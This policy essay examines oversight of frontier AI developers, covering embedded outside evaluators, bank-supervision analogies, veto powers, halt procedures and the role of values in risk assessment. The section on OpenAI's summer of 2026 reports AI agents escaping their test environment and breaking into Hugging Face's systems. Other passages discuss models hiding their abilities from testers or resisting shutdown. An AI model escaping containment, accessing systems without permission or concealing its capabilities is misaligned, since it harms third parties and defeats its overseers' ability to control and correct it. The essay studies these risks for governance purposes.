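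The framework also provides no way to block a release. A developer that disliked a private body's verdict could leave the framework and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. That risk does little to deter the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, however many people it harms. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise, or the developer might have no special protection.

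### Embedded evaluators

An annual audit can miss a lot, especially if the developer decides what to show the auditor. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes in public. They would also report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

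Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The White House Accord later included a pledge to use external auditors.

Embedded evaluation responds to the problem of passing knowledge upward by placing evaluators where the knowledge is. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and speak directly to employees. The announcement also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at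 least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

The first team with employee-like access came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

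METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. In all these arrangements, an evaluator can warn that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic decides whether to train, use or release it.

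The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

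The concern is reasonable because publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race worse. But when material is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted material, which is more than most company reports offer.

The assessment also complicates the argument that developers know best. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's and Anthropic's researchers probably understood it better than a distant board would have, but both groups were uncertain what to make of it.

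OpenAI moved more slowly. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that in October the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals matter because an embedded evaluator who can interview anyone will still learn little if employees are afraid to talk. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted the arrangement.

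### The comparison with banks

Jay Clayton, the former Securities and Exchange Commission chairman who leads the Super Intelligence Force, expects oversight of AI to develop through discussion between companies and officials. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he compared it with the risk models that the financial industry developed with the Federal Reserve and the commission. The comparison is good in some respects, since banks, like AI developers, understand their own business better than officials do. But bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis gives little reason for confidence in this approach.

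From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb trading losses. The best-known financial risk models estimate "value at risk", a level of loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. Supervisors compared the models' estimates with actual results. If a bank's losses were supposed to exceed the estimate on 1 per cent of days, it should have seen two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A bank that had five or more could face a higher capital requirement, and if it had ten or more, supervisors presumed that its model was faulty.

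AI developers have no comparable check on their estimates of catastrophic risk. A company that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 cannot test that estimate against 250 results a year. Even with such checks, the banks' models failed badly. Many relied on data from years when American house prices mostly rose, and value at risk does not show how large the rare losses might be.

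The Securities and Exchange Commission ran a voluntary scheme that was even closer to Clayton's proposal. In 2004 it invited the largest investment banks to join. Five accepted supervision of their whole business, and in return their brokerage arms could use their own models to calculate capital. In 2008 Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had to find buyers, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Christopher Cox, then the commission's chairman, closed the scheme that September and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

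The commission's inspector general found that its staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns, including a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank reduce the risk. Like the embedded evaluators, the staff had good access to the company and noticed some of the problems. Bear Stearns met the scheme's capital requirements when it collapsed. Economists still disagree about how much the scheme contributed to the crisis, and compulsory supervision did not guarantee safety either, since Citigroup needed a rescue despite having government examiners working inside it.

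Anthropic has also compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, he says, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

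A defender of Clayton's approach could point to the history of bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it began by agreement among the banks and that statutes made it binding only later. After 2008, the Federal Reserve also began to estimate large banks' losses with its own models and relied less on the banks' models. If AI oversight develops in the same way, the voluntary stage could be useful preparation for stronger oversight. But some of the strongest banking rules came only after very expensive failures, and an AI developer's first major failure might be much harder to repair.

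### Who benefits from going ahead

The people who know a frontier model best are often those who gain most from its release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it under multi-year commitments. The company was also preparing to go public. Its managers may sincerely want to be careful, but they have committed to payments that depend on selling more AI.

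Outside evaluators have ties to the AI industry. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluation work, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing the technology is safe. The developers also choose who evaluates them.

These ties have not kept evaluators from criticising developers. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its original review, published in May with an updated version, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR found a weakness and made it public, as defenders say an outside check should, but it could not require Anthropic to act on it.

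Defenders hope publicity will be enough to change a company's behaviour. The forum essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers do not have to take part, but many do because good ratings help them sell cars. The comparison works best for faults customers care about. A car buyer wants to survive a crash, whereas a business that buys an AI system may care little whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

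### Why no developer will slow down alone

Good information is of little use to a developer that feels unable to act on it. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower pace, but each believes that slowing alone would give the other the lead. Both will continue at full speed, however well their engineers understand the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the leading laboratories see their position in much this way. In September 2026, their leaders said that capabilities were improving too quickly, but that no company could slow down alone.

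Anthropic had already changed its policy to fit this reasoning. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, removing a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The promise therefore no longer applied in close races, when the temptation to neglect safety is probably strongest. Less than seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

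The change also exposes a weakness in embedded evaluation. Evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments, but the company can rewrite them. A team that arrived in January 2026 could have reported a breach if Anthropic had failed to pause when its policy required it. By March, the same conduct might have complied with the policy.

Defenders can point out that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worse than a weaker one it will honour. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would also lose influence over the industry, perhaps to less careful companies. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had earlier defended revising commitments often in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that research on AI risk might take decades to mature, so companies should try out imperfect commitments and improve them as they learn.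 He wanted critics to pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revised their rules and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

This defence is good when a company changes a rule because a test turned out to be useless or a safeguard unnecessary, but much weaker when the company drops a rule because its rivals are close behind, since the risk from its models is no smaller than before.

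Another reply is that officials would face the same race. Clayton told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high", and a government that feared China might push a project as hard as any company. Moving the decision to Washington could end competition among American developers, but it would leave competition between countries.

Embedded evaluators might ease the race between developers. A company will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors have done so, and evaluators inside each company could check. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary standards would work better with the "verifiability" that evaluators provide. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those inspectors were checking compliance with a treaty, and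 AI developers have not yet agreed on a common limit that evaluators could check. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

In November 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He has never argued that developers should have the final say. Outlook India reports that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports giving the government authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks.

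## The case for a power to stop instead of a power to direct

An official could have the power to stop a developer's work but not to direct it, so the developer would decide what to do after a halt. People who favour this arrangement think an overseer needs less knowledge to stop dangerous work than to steer it. They would limit the power to a few actions, decide in advance when the overseer should use it, and test it before an emergency.

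### Why stopping may take less knowledge

An overseer who has good reason to think a project's present plan is too dangerous knows enough to stop the project, but to direct it well she would have to compare many possible plans and work out which would succeed. Similarly, a train passenger who smells smoke can pull the emergency cord without knowing how to drive the train or what is burning.

A mistaken order to stop is also easier to repair than a mistaken instruction about how to build a model. If an overseer halts a safe training run, the developer loses time and money but can usually start again. An overseer who orders engineers to use a safety method she has misunderstood may create a danger they would have avoided. A power to stop is less tempting to abuse, too, because someone who can only switch a model off cannot order it to spy on her opponents.

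An official who can stop a release but not direct the developer could still abuse that power by offering to let the release through if the developer does something else she wants. She would then be directing the company without any right to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose rules that would make this harder by specifying what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and by giving the developer a quick right of appeal.

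The comparison with the train has a weakness, because everyone recognises smoke but few people would recognise the signs that a model is hiding its abilities.

### Who can say no

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. Technical control means people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A laboratory with a reliable off switch has technical control, but it lacks institutional control if nobody dares to use the switch or if the person in charge of it hears about problems a month late.

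Under their full definition of control, someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. That person must also answer for failing to act when action was necessary. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic can detect problems and challenge decisions, but they cannot interrupt anything.

The paper puts three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

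1. Who inside the organisation can stop the work, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree with it?
3. What happens if AI systems help to build new ones faster than anyone can check them?

A company could easily reply with vague reassurance, so Rosenbacke and colleagues count a reply as an answer only if it includes a named person, a start date for the arrangement, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never used or tested a stop can still pass by admitting it.

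This test is strict enough that OpenAI would fail it on the public record, even if its Safety and Security Committee works well in private. The committee has a named chair and a starting date, but the chair has declined to say whether it ever delayed a release, so the public has no count of stops and no evidence that one occurred.

The requirement to use or test the power is probably the most valuable part. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about it for years. FINMA never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. However, they do not want to reward regulators for stopping things often, since frequent stops may indicate either a vigilant supervisor or poor earlier controls. They consider the number of decisions that changed after someone objected more informative.

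A laboratory could start by publishing its answers, which needs nobody else's agreement. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop the work, and eventually a law would bind companies that refused to sign. Since a binding stop would put the first company to accept it at a disadvantage, the contract would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that even then, a laboratory might withdraw or move to another country if a stop threatened years of work.

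They base much of their case on a list of fifty older institutions, including the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid official acts but not run the state. They present these as illustrations and acknowledge that neither the list nor the theory they draw on proves that their measures would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

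### Time to build and time to check

To answer the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish two durations for every new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months and one team needs three months to review each. After a year the developer has built six models and the team has reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt", meaning that the developer moves on to new models before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in earlier ones.

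The two figures do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The point at which they become equal has no special significance either. The developer would therefore also publish a rule listing the checks it must complete before taking the next major step. Ideally an outside supervisor would time both periods, since a developer could start timing the first one late or shorten the second by leaving out the hardest questions.

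This suits a lay overseer quite well. She does not need to read code to see that three reviews are unfinished, and she can insist that the developer finish them. She would still need help to judge whether the reviewers had checked the right things.

### How a halt would work

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the mechanics of a halt in more detail, for a government AGI project. Her procedure starts with the people who are likely to see a danger first:

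1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run, however junior that person is. One designated colleague carries out the instruction, and nobody else has to approve it.
2. The person who asked for the halt justifies it to the audit and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
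4. If nobody resolves the problem at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

The role of designated colleague would rotate among senior staff. Whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to prevent a shutdown.

The president could also order an immediate halt through the designated person, for reasons the engineers might not know about, such as a diplomatic crisis in which a hostile country was threatening to act against the project.

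Training has already stopped by the time the board meets. To restart it, the technical team must present a safety case, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that resuming should require a supermajority. This makes the overseers' task easier, because they can keep the run stopped until they are convinced that it is safe, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

Letting any employee stop the work also lets a spy or a disgruntled engineer stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the audit or risk team would have to respond quickly. She worries that this would be too slow if a model could become uncontrollable within hours. She also notes that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do. Toyota has long accepted a similar risk in its factories, where any line worker can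 pull a cord to stop production.

Warnings can also travel much faster when an organisation prepares for them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast channel only helps once someone realises that a message is urgent.

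### OpenAI's summer of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their closed environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) gives the dates of the early signs, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates of the attack and its discovery.

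| Date in 2026 | What happened | Approximate time since the first signs |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide not to stop the test | 1 month |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins | 6 weeks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 7 weeks |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 8 weeks |
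| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 12 weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back | 13 weeks |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs to understand what its agents had done, but stopping was much quicker. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some of its research immediately after the incident. It did not give a starting date for the two-week training pause it announced in August, but the pause probably began in July, because Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported by 30 July that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

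These dates count against the view that stopping takes little knowledge. On 27 June, eleven days before the main attack, the staff on call could apparently have stopped the test, but they looked into the alert and decided they did not need to. An outside overseer with the same power would have had to rely on their account, and would probably have made the same decision, only later.

The staff may not have been careless. A company that runs huge numbers of tests must see many oddities that turn out not to matter, and OpenAI described the missed signals as clearer "with the benefit of hindsight". Rosenbacke and colleagues caution against drawing a general rule from one incident, but they think laboratories should record how long it takes to properly assess an important sign after it appears.

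The interval might grow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, studied the incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can control more capable ones. Future agents may be better at hiding what they do, so the early signs may be harder to see than they were in May.

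The companies paused some of their own work that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pauses show that developers can stop for a few weeks, but they don't show whether an outsider could force them to.

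### Limits fixed in advance

If people take weeks to understand a warning, they can decide beforehand what to do when they do not understand it. The New York Stock Exchange did something similar after the 1987 crash, when it introduced rules that halt trading if prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to diagnose a panic while it is happening.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the incident. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that it is a false alarm. A pause should come within about an hour of detection.

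The rule also means that staff need a good enough reason to continue a test, whereas in June they seem to have asked whether they had a good enough reason to stop. If the rule had applied on 27 June and the system had treated that alert as critical, they would probably have paused the test before the main attack.

Rules like this depend on the monitoring system detecting a serious violation and on people acting promptly when it does. Even then, a halt can be slow. OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop a run that its monitoring system had flagged. A company can also change its own rule, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause. If an outside body controlled the limit, the company would find it harder to abandon when it became inconvenient.

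Hastings-Woodhouse would set two limits for each dangerous ability. Reaching the lower one would require the technical team to report to the project's leaders, which would give overseers some warning before they needed to act. Reaching the higher one would require a pause. To make the higher limit meaningful, she wants tests of whether a model could really cause a disaster, for example by guiding an amateur through every step of designing and using a biological weapon. Such tests would be expensive, and researchers may not develop good enough ones in time. In her view, clear evidence that researchers cannot develop them in time should itself trigger a pause.

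That principle helps a lay overseer, who can see that nobody knows how to test for a danger even if she could not design the test herself. But someone still has to choose the limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". The expert work moves to the writing of the rule, when the overseer has months to take advice and hear objections. She could still set the limit too low and stop safe work, or too high and miss the danger.

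### False alarms and the cost of delay

Even a good monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 runs a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and its system detects nine of the dangerous runs but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. Only nine of the roughly 109 alerts, or about one in twelve, would be real. An overseer would be right to stop every flagged run if catching one dangerous run justified halting about twelve runs.

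Twelve halts of an hour each would certainly be worth it to prevent a catastrophe, but twelve halts of three months would shut the developer down for three years if they came one after another. This is a strong argument for the staged procedure that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, with short pauses on weak evidence and long ones only after senior people have examined the case. Frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore warnings, so the next real one may be treated the same way as the one on 27 June.

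Safeguards use resources and slow research even when they stop nothing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that higher security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Delays can also harm the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack. If a delay keeps a useful tool from the people defending those systems, criminals have longer to exploit the weaknesses it would have found.

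Developers worry most about losing ground to competitors, and a long halt imposed on one company could have that effect. But short pauses seem bearable. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, and four days later it said it planned to make Astra available soon. The company and its investors would have had much more reason to resist a pause that lasted a year.

### What a veto leaves to the developer

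An overseer who can only stop development might not get the outcome she wants, even if she always knows when to stop it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in a 1978 model of public spending, in which an agency (the "agenda-setter") proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject.

The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI development. Pace can be placed on a scale where 0 is the status quo, with no further development, and higher numbers mean faster development. The overseer thinks 4 would be best, while the developer wants 10. The overseer judges each pace by its distance from 4, whether it is slower or faster.

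If the overseer has directive authority, she orders her ideal pace, 4. If she only has a veto, the developer proposes a pace, and she gets 0 if she refuses. Since 0 is 4 points below her ideal, she will accept any pace up to 4 points above it, which is 8. At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and by assumption she accepts. The developer knows this, so it offers 8.

The veto keeps the pace below 10, but the overseer ends up with an outcome she considers no better than stopping altogether, and the developer gets most of what it wanted. The developer gains this advantage by choosing what to offer, without having to lie about the risks.

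How much the developer can gain depends on what happens if the overseer refuses its proposal. If work would continue at a pace of 2, the overseer would be only 2 points from her ideal of 4 and would accept nothing above 6. The worse a complete halt looks to her, the more the developer can ask for. A government that fears losing a race with China is therefore in a weak bargaining position, even if it has an undisputed right to refuse.

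An overseer who does not understand the technology may also think that a plan amounts to 7 when it amounts to 9, and accept something she would have refused if she had understood it. The developer could err in the other direction. If it does not know exactly how much she will tolerate, it may offer less than 8 to be safe.

An overseer who can halt development repeatedly has more power than one with a single vote. If the developer works at a pace of 8, she could halt work for half the year and bring the average down to 4. But that would waste much of the engineers' time, and it would not help if the danger came from how fast they worked between halts.

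She could do better by announcing a limit of 4 in advance and making it very hard to waive. The developer would then offer 4, because it would rather work at 4 than not at all. She must be unable to give in, because if the developer offered 7, she would rather accept it than impose a complete halt. But the right to choose the limit is already part of directive authority, and to choose it well she has to know why 4 is safer than 8.

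## Whether goals can be set without deciding technical questions

An overseer who limits the pace of AI development has to know what each pace would involve, so even this broad choice is partly technical. Yet most schemes for dividing authority over AI assume that overseers can choose the ends and leave the means to experts. This assumption is much older than AI, and both philosophers and regulators have tried to make it work.

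### Citizens in the driver's seat

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, uses this division to answer an objection to democracy that goes back to Plato. The objection is that a state cannot govern well without experts, but if experts make the decisions, the citizens no longer rule. The blog post *Values Only Voting* (2017) quotes Christiano's solution, which gives citizens "the task of defining the aims the society is to pursue". Legislators work out the means with the help of experts. Christiano (2015) writes in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that this puts citizens in the driver's seat, provided that everyone else faithfully pursues the aims they have chosen.

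Christiano gives citizens the job of choosing society's aims because a modern society has no publicly accepted experts on aims. Some people may understand justice better than others, but citizens disagree about who those people are, and giving some citizens extra power would openly favour their interests. Leaving the means to others need not be much of a sacrifice. Christiano (2019) points out in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that people constantly rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasons they do not understand, and are better off for it.

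An AI overseer would choose aims on the citizens' behalf. Under Christiano's conditions, it would have to make those aims reasonably definite and decide how to trade them off when they conflict. An instruction to develop AI quickly and safely doesn't meet these conditions, because the developer would still decide how much safety to give up for speed. An instruction to accept a year's delay if it would halve the chance of a catastrophe comes much closer, although somebody would still have to work out whether the delay would reduce the risk that much.

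Christiano added another condition after criticism from Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, whose *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* examines his theory. He had thought experts only needed to pursue the citizens' aims, even if citizens could not tell whether they were doing so. He now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence in the experts and some way to respond when they lose it. He expects rival researchers and parties to warn of seriously bad work, so citizens would not have to check it themselves. But he grants that citizens cannot evaluate many of the disagreements among experts, which is a large exception for AI because experts disagree so much about it.

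### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Regulators make a similar division between risk assessment and risk management. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) for this distinction. That report dealt mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer. The Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) found that regulators were still following this scheme.

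A full risk assessment has four steps, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. Hazard identification. Does the chemical cause the disease at all? Does the model give any real help?
2. Dose-response assessment. How much does a given dose raise the chance of disease? How much does a given amount of help raise the chance of an attack?
3. Exposure assessment. How many people encounter the chemical, and how much of it? Who could use the model, and with which safeguards?
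4. Risk characterisation. What is the overall risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

None of these steps seems to require a view about which risks are worth taking, but the 1983 report found that such views influence them anyway. The evidence usually has gaps, and assessors must choose among several scientifically plausible ways to fill them.

Cancer tests on animals are a good example. Researchers use high doses to make any effect easier to detect, then use a mathematical model to estimate the risk at the much lower doses that people encounter. The largest experiment that *The Nature of Risk Assessment* describes used 24,000 animals, and could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 per cent. Regulators often care about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In that range, models that fit the animal data about equally well can give very different estimates.

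Biology rules out some of the models but does not narrow them to one. An assessor who picks a cautious model will report a higher risk, and regulators may then ban a chemical they would otherwise have allowed. *Assuming the Conclusions*, a study of American cancer guidelines from 1976 to 1984, examines ten disputes of this kind and finds that the choices were partly political. Such choices can also be too cautious. Belzer, in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, complained that federal agencies relied on such conservative assumptions that it was often hard to tell serious hazards from trivial ones.

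Similarly, AI testers can measure how much a model helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks, but they have to infer how much it would help a terrorist make a real weapon.

The committee expected such choices to remain part of risk assessment. It recommended written guidelines that tell assessors in advance which assumption to use when the data are inadequate, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. An overseer of AI development could do the same, for instance by telling testers to assume that a model is hiding some of its ability unless they have good evidence that it isn't. A lay overseer could reasonably set this rule after hearing its drawbacks, since it mainly depends on how cautious she wants to be. But experts would still have to judge whether the evidence in a particular case was good enough to set the assumption aside.

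### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have long argued about whether scientists can make that kind of judgment without relying on values. The "argument from inductive risk" concerns the risk of error when someone draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version in 1953:

1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
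2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to accept the hypothesis if it were false.
4. Therefore scientists have to make value judgments as part of their scientific work.

In Rudner's example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

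Suppose AI testers ask a model 20 times for help with a dangerous virus, and it fails every time. A model that succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts would still fail all 20 in about one test out of 20. After 300 straight failures, the testers could rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence. Twenty attempts might be plenty if the model could do little harm. Whether 300 are enough for a virus depends on how many people it could kill, and testers who stop at 300 have in effect judged the remaining risk acceptable.

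Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had received dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours will miss fewer real cancers but raise more false alarms. AI testers make a similar choice when a model gives a half-useful answer. If they count it as a failure, the model will look less capable and therefore safer.

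Douglas does not think this allows scientists to believe whatever they like. Values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not evidence themselves. A tester can insist on more proof of safety because an error could kill thousands of people, but she should not call a model safe because her employer needs the money.

### Reporting probabilities

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. He also thought that scientists could not set the right standard of proof, because people use the same finding for decisions with very different stakes. For example, a finding about how well a model understands viruses might interest both a school choosing teaching software and an agency worried about terrorism.

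Jeffrey's proposal suits a divided scheme well, since experts would estimate the chance of a disaster and the overseer would decide whether it was too high. It is also a good rule for safety cases, because a developer that calls a model "safe" has decided how much risk is acceptable, while one that gives a probability leaves that decision to the overseer.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about its value and must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person may be 80 per cent confident of something without also having a belief about her own confidence. Douglas's example is harder to answer, because a probability calculated from a count of tumours already depends on the pathologist's choices about the doubtful slides.

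Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of value-free science, suggests that scientists hedge their findings until the findings are beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a range instead of a single figure. This avoids taking sides, but it gives the overseer less guidance. A range for the risk of AI catastrophe that all the experts would accept might be too wide to be useful to her.

### Two teams and one limit

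Suppose an overseer has to decide on a release that will either bring a benefit or cause a disaster, and she counts the disaster as 1,000 times as weighty as the benefit. If the benefit is worth 1 unit and *p* is the probability of disaster, the expected value of the release is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The overseer has set a definite trade-off, as Christiano requires, without any technical knowledge.

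She then asks two expert teams for the probability of disaster. The optimistic team says 0.02 per cent, which makes the release worth about 0.8 units. The pessimistic team says 0.5 per cent, which makes it worth about minus 4. Whether the overseer should approve the release therefore depends on which team she believes.

Her trade-off has little effect on this result. Whether she counted the disaster as 200 times as weighty as the benefit or 4,900 times, the optimists' figure would favour release and the pessimists' figure would count against it. The outcome depends on whose estimate is used, which is a technical choice.

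Averaging the estimates does not avoid the problem. The ordinary average is 0.26 per cent, well above her limit. For small probabilities, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two estimates), which is 0.1 per cent, almost exactly at the limit. If she used a weighted average, she could approve the release only by giving the optimists more than 83 per cent of the weight, and she would need some reason to trust them that much. She could also always use the highest estimate, but then a single very pessimistic team could block every release, and someone would have to decide which teams to consult.

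She would do better to ask why the teams disagree. They might agree that the chance of disaster is 0.01 per cent if the model did its best in the tests, and 10 per cent if it hid its abilities. Their two estimates would then differ because the optimists put the chance that it hid them at 0.1 per cent and the pessimists at 4.9 per cent. The overseer would know that the dispute is about whether the model hid its abilities, and she could delay the release while someone investigates. But she would have to decide when the investigation had gone far enough, which raises Rudner's problem again.

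A lay overseer can apply her own values to disputed science when all the credible estimates fall on the same side of her limit. If the teams had said 0.5 and 5 per cent, for example, she could have refused the release without deciding which team was right, despite the tenfold difference.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the American government had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The decision mixed technical and moral questions. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the bomb to obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more. Because the Atomic Energy Act had put civilians in charge, scientists advised the commissioners, the commissioners advised President Truman, and Truman decided.

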